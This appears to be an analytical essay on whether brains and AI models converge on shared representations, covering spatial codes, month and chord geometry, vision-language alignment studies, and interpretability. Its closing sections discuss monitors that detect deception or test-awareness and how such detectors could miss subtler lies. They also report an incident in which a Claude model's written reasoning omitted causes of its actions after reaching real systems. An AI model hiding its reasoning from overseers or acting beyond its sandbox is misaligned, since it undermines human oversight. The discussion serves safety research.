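Inheritance from a common ancestor cannot easily account for the fly's heading circuit, and it does not predict why monkeys and chickadees, but apparently not rats, have place codes that respond to gaze. Shared constraints explain both more naturally, and they also help explain why some features vary between species. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone report that a third to a half of the cells in one part of the rat hippocampus are active during foraging, compared with about 5% in macaques, although the number of active cells is similar. Larger brains may therefore use their extra cells to store more maps rather than to make each map more detailed.

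The claim that all animals use the same spatial code fits the evidence least well, because titmice navigate capably without detectable lattices. The weaker claim that capable navigators represent their position or heading in some form fits all the species in the table. The most informative new case would be an animal such as the octopus, which navigates with a large brain that evolved separately from that of vertebrates. If octopuses had a lattice, they could not plausibly have inherited it from their common ancestor with mammals.

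## How far a match in spatial codes supports convergence on other concepts

Universality is a claim about representations in general, and location is only one thing a learner can represent. Evidence from navigation therefore supports the general claim only to the extent that other concepts resemble location.

### Why position is an easy case

Position on a floor has only two dimensions. It also has strong symmetry, because a step north has the same effect everywhere, and theorists derive lattices from this symmetry. Finally, all navigators in a room share the same physical space. Sight, touch and a running total of steps all carry information about the same location, so learners with different senses can still arrive at the same answer.

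Some concepts in language share these features. Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a smooth curve, and a linear decoder can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from the models' activity. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to a symmetry in text. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them.

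The reasoning resembles the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which a correlation that depends only on displacement breaks down into waves. Suppose the months have numbers from 0 to 11 and neighbouring months appear together most often. The strongest wave then completes one cycle per year. A learner that keeps the cosine and sine of this wave gives month m the coordinates

(cos 30m°, sin 30m°),

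which places December beside January. Karkada and colleagues proved such results for simple models that assign each word a vector, and their predictions also matched large language models. The circle survived even when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They show that this happens when a hidden variable controls the statistics. Here the variable is presumably the time of year, which also affects how often each month appears near words such as "snow".

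*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry. Transposing or inverting a major or minor chord gives another major or minor chord. The theory uses this symmetry to derive the circle of fifths, an arrangement of musical keys.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far several concepts share the features of position.

| Concept | Dimensions | Symmetry | Shared truth behind different data |
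|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a floor | Two | Strong | Yes |
| Month | One, forming a loop | Strong | Yes, though calendars are conventions |
| Location of a city | Two | Approximate | Yes |
| Musical chord | Few | Strong | Partly, since harmony varies between cultures |
| Breed of dog | Many | None obvious | Partly, since breeders set the boundaries |
| Deception | Unknown | None known | Disputed, since it depends on beliefs and intentions |

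The results for months and chords therefore extend the spatial case to similar concepts. They do not favour universality over the view that convergence requires shared constraints, because the symmetry is in the text and language models learn from much the same text. Nobody has identified a comparable symmetry for a concept such as deception, so these theorems make no prediction about it.

### What a match in space is worth

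Bayes' rule shows how much a match should change someone's mind. The odds in favour of a hypothesis after seeing a match are

odds before × P(match if the hypothesis is true) / P(match if it is false).

The hypothesis here is that capable learners generally converge on the same representations. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the odds start at 1 to 1.

| Evidence | Chance if learners generally converge | Chance if they do not | Odds afterwards |
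|---|---|---|---|
| A match from a network with a designed target | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 to 1 |
| A match from an untaught agent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 |

A designed target makes the match likely whichever view is correct, so the match raises the probability of general convergence only from 50% to 53%. The match from an untaught agent raises it from 50% to 75%. It would take more than nine independent matches from networks with a designed target to provide as much evidence as one from an untaught agent, and networks that share a target are not independent.

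Selective reporting weakens both kinds of evidence. Suppose researchers try five independent designs for an untaught agent and publish only if at least one develops lattices. If learners generally converge, at least one success is almost certain. If they don't, each design has a 0.7 chance of failing, so the probability of at least one success is still 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. A reader who knows this should raise the odds of general convergence only to 1.2 to 1. For designed targets, the odds would hardly change.

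The unpublished failures would also be informative. If the researchers reported all five designs and exactly one had succeeded, the odds would be about 800 to 1 against general convergence. The figure is extreme because the invented numbers make failure very unlikely under convergence, but it shows why the failed networks in the sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues are as valuable as the successful ones.

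A more serious difficulty with generalising from space is that the value of 0.3 assumes a match in space is unlikely without general convergence. Learners might instead converge only on easy concepts like position. If that hypothesis also gives the match a probability of 0.9, the match does not change the odds between it and general convergence. Evidence about navigation cannot distinguish the two, so researchers have to look at other concepts.

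### Whether models of images and text converge

The largest body of evidence on concepts other than space concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, who found that more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked whether model size could explain this trend.

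They used the same 1,024 pairs of images and captions as Huh and colleagues and two main kinds of measure. A local measure finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, and counts how many they share. A global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the inputs in one model with those in the other.

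Large models can score well on CKA for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When there are few inputs, even unrelated representations have some similarity in wide models, which have many units per layer. Researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Chance agreement between neighbours is much less of a problem because it depends on the number of neighbours and inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 1%.

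To correct for size, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of layers. They did this many times to find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the original score falls below the threshold. In an invented example, a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the large model no longer looks better aligned.

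Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As language ability rose, the models' representations matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, since networks that matched in their full geometry would also match in their neighbourhoods.

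Under this weaker hypothesis, very different spatial codes would count as alike. A place code and a grid code with several modules both give nearby positions similar activity, so each position has largely the same nearest neighbours in both codes. The codes differ over larger distances, because a grid code makes some distant positions more similar than others. Convergence on neighbourhoods would therefore be no reason to expect a lattice.

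In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbourhoods in vision and language models match closely. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million samples, the overlap between one vision model's neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62.

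The overlap between images and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when ability is measured with reasoning tests, although the trend partly continues with tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

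Other researchers defend a broader convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and says the open question is what models align towards. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures differed in more than scale, because the local one used the identity of neighbours and the global one used numerical similarities. You and colleagues built a global measure that, like the local one, does not compare numerical distances. For each model, they linked all the inputs into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap generally grew with model capacity, even after calibration. The trend flattened when they also required the link lengths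 to agree.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question parts of all these arguments. They show that calibrating the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend, because the threshold depends on the layers that vary along the most dimensions. Calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for the Pythia models. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four model families they tested.

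This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't show that its defenders are right. Shi and colleagues also found that normalising the data differently reversed the trend in one model family. Two of their families had only three model sizes, too few for a reliable trend. They also found that about 88% of the shared links in You and colleagues' test joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of the apparently global agreement was local.

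They replied to Koepke and colleagues that with a larger collection, the same measure compares finer detail, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. Koepke and colleagues had already made this point about scale, and it does not undermine their main conclusion. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the overlap between vision and language models also fell much faster than the overlap between two vision models. The representations of images and text seem to match in coarse structure, but the evidence that they match in fine structure is weak.

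Models can also have similar representations before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Differences in effective dimension could contribute to this gap, since they change the CKA score of unrelated representations. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute all similarity to a common model of the world.

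The answer also depends on which differences between representations researchers choose to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that almost any two representations match when the comparison uses few inputs and a very flexible linear mapping, but that models of different widths would rarely match if exact distances had to be the same.

### Shared geometry across human brains

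Allowing only rotations and reflections, which preserve every distance, is a stricter standard than allowing a flexible linear mapping. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) used this standard to compare brain activity in eight people who had looked at photographs in an fMRI scanner. Each person saw up to 10,000 images, most of which no other participant saw.

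The researchers first trained a separate encoder for each person. It compressed the brain's responses into a shorter list of numbers and learned to give similar lists when the person saw the same image again. To align two people, they grouped each person's responses into clusters and matched clusters across the two using the similarities among each person's own clusters. They used these rough matches to calculate a first rotation from one person's space to the other's, then refined it by repeatedly pairing each response with its nearest neighbours in the other person's space. The method never used an image that both people had seen. The researchers then combined the rotations between all pairs of people into one shared space.

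For the test, they took 515 images that everyone had seen and used one person's response to find the matching response in another person.

| Comparison | Average rank of the correct image | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 258 | 0.2% |
| Two people, aligned without shared images | 2.11 | 82% |
| Two people, best alignment with shared images | 1.64 | 89% |
| Artificial network to a person, best alignment | 5.86 | 51% |

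This is impressive evidence that the encoded responses have a similar geometry, because the method could not have matched them if their geometries differed arbitrarily. In practice, a decoder fitted to one person's responses could also predict that person's brain activity from someone else's, with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.43 when it used the person's own responses.

But the result provides little evidence about whether capable learners in general converge. People share an anatomy, an evolutionary history and much of their visual experience, so we would expect considerable agreement under each of the competing views. In Bayesian terms, the result is closer to the match from a designed target than to the one from an untaught agent. The encoders also shared an architecture and a training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated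 the effect of this shared design from the effect of the brains. They could do so by using a different encoder design for each person.

The shared-constraints view would predict the weaker match between artificial networks and brains. The match was weaker even though the alignment with networks had the advantage of being fitted with paired images and a more flexible mapping. However, the comparison is not entirely even, because the encoders had filtered both people's responses in the same way but had not filtered the networks' activity.

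### What researchers can expect to find inside a network

If brains and networks share representations, interpretability researchers can use neuroscience to decide what to look for. Banino and colleagues made this argument in 2018, when they wrote that existing research on grid cells had made their agent much easier to interpret. That research had given them tools, such as rate maps and grid scores, and a hypothesis about how the agent computed its route.

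Such guidance can also mislead. In several trained networks, band cells seem to do most of the path integration, but they have low grid scores. A researcher who knew only about grid cells could search for high grid scores, describe the hexagonal units, which are the most brain-like part of the network, and miss the band cells.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The researchers traced which internal features influenced the decision. Some were active when the current line had reached a certain number of characters, and others when the end of the line was a certain distance away. The work did not begin with neuroscience, but the researchers then noted that the second group resembles neurons that fire at particular distances from a wall.

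The researchers described the mechanism before they noticed the resemblance, so they are harder to accuse of searching until they found a match. The features also came from a model whose designers had not set out to reproduce spatial cells. But the number of characters in a line is itself a position in one dimension, so it is one of the easy concepts.

Convergence would also affect whether researchers can expect to find human concepts in a network. People who monitor AI systems look for representations of deception, harmful intent or awareness of being tested. If capable learners generally converge, or if these concepts are natural abstractions, a sufficiently capable system should contain them. A shared geometry could also let researchers build a detector for a concept in one network and transfer it to another. But if only coarse neighbourhoods match, the detector might catch obvious lies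 and miss subtler ones that the second network organises differently.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose, by contrast, that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. Convergence would not rule these out, because two networks could converge on a distinction that no human could describe.

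Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is that a property of a network's internal state can be defined as any set of possible states, which gives far more properties than there are short descriptions. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. This argument proves very little on its own, since it applies equally to ten neurons in a rat. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that no system uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which properties a trained model represents.

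Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger argument about method. Many interpretability techniques start with a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and then look for activity that corresponds to it. Researchers who search this way will mostly find familiar concepts, whatever else the network contains. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of alien life in such a large universe. People may have found none because of where they looked. Searching only for human concepts is another form of selective reporting, because it rarely turns up unfamiliar representations that could count against convergence.

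They suggest starting from the network instead. Researchers would look for a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, change it to see whether the network's behaviour changes consistently, and only then ask what it means. A good candidate would have stable effects but fit no human label well. Their examples so far are hypothetical, and a poor fit might only mean that nobody has thought of the right label yet.

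This order of work is possible, because physiologists measured the spacing, orientation and phase of grid-cell lattices before anyone agreed on what the lattices were for, and theorists still disagree. But grid cells encode a familiar variable, position, in an unfamiliar format, so a researcher who had never imagined a hexagonal code could still have decoded a rat's position from it. Xeno-representations would be harder to find because the variable would also be unfamiliar, and researchers would have no obvious quantity to decode.

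The safety concern is that tests cover only the dangers people have thought to name. Pierucci and colleagues discuss incidents in which Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, while a faulty setup let them reach real computer systems. One model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite substantial evidence that they were real. Anthropic later cautioned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues use this to show that a readable explanation can leave out part of what caused an action, but they do not treat it as evidence of a xeno-representation.

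The shared-constraints view makes a more specific prediction than either side of this argument. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they should contain many human concepts, as Pierucci and colleagues also expect. The overlap should shrink as training depends less on human text and more on other pressures. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents began with human language and then trained together on a task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to them. Researchers could test whether internal representations also drift by measuring how well detectors for human concepts work before, during and after such training.
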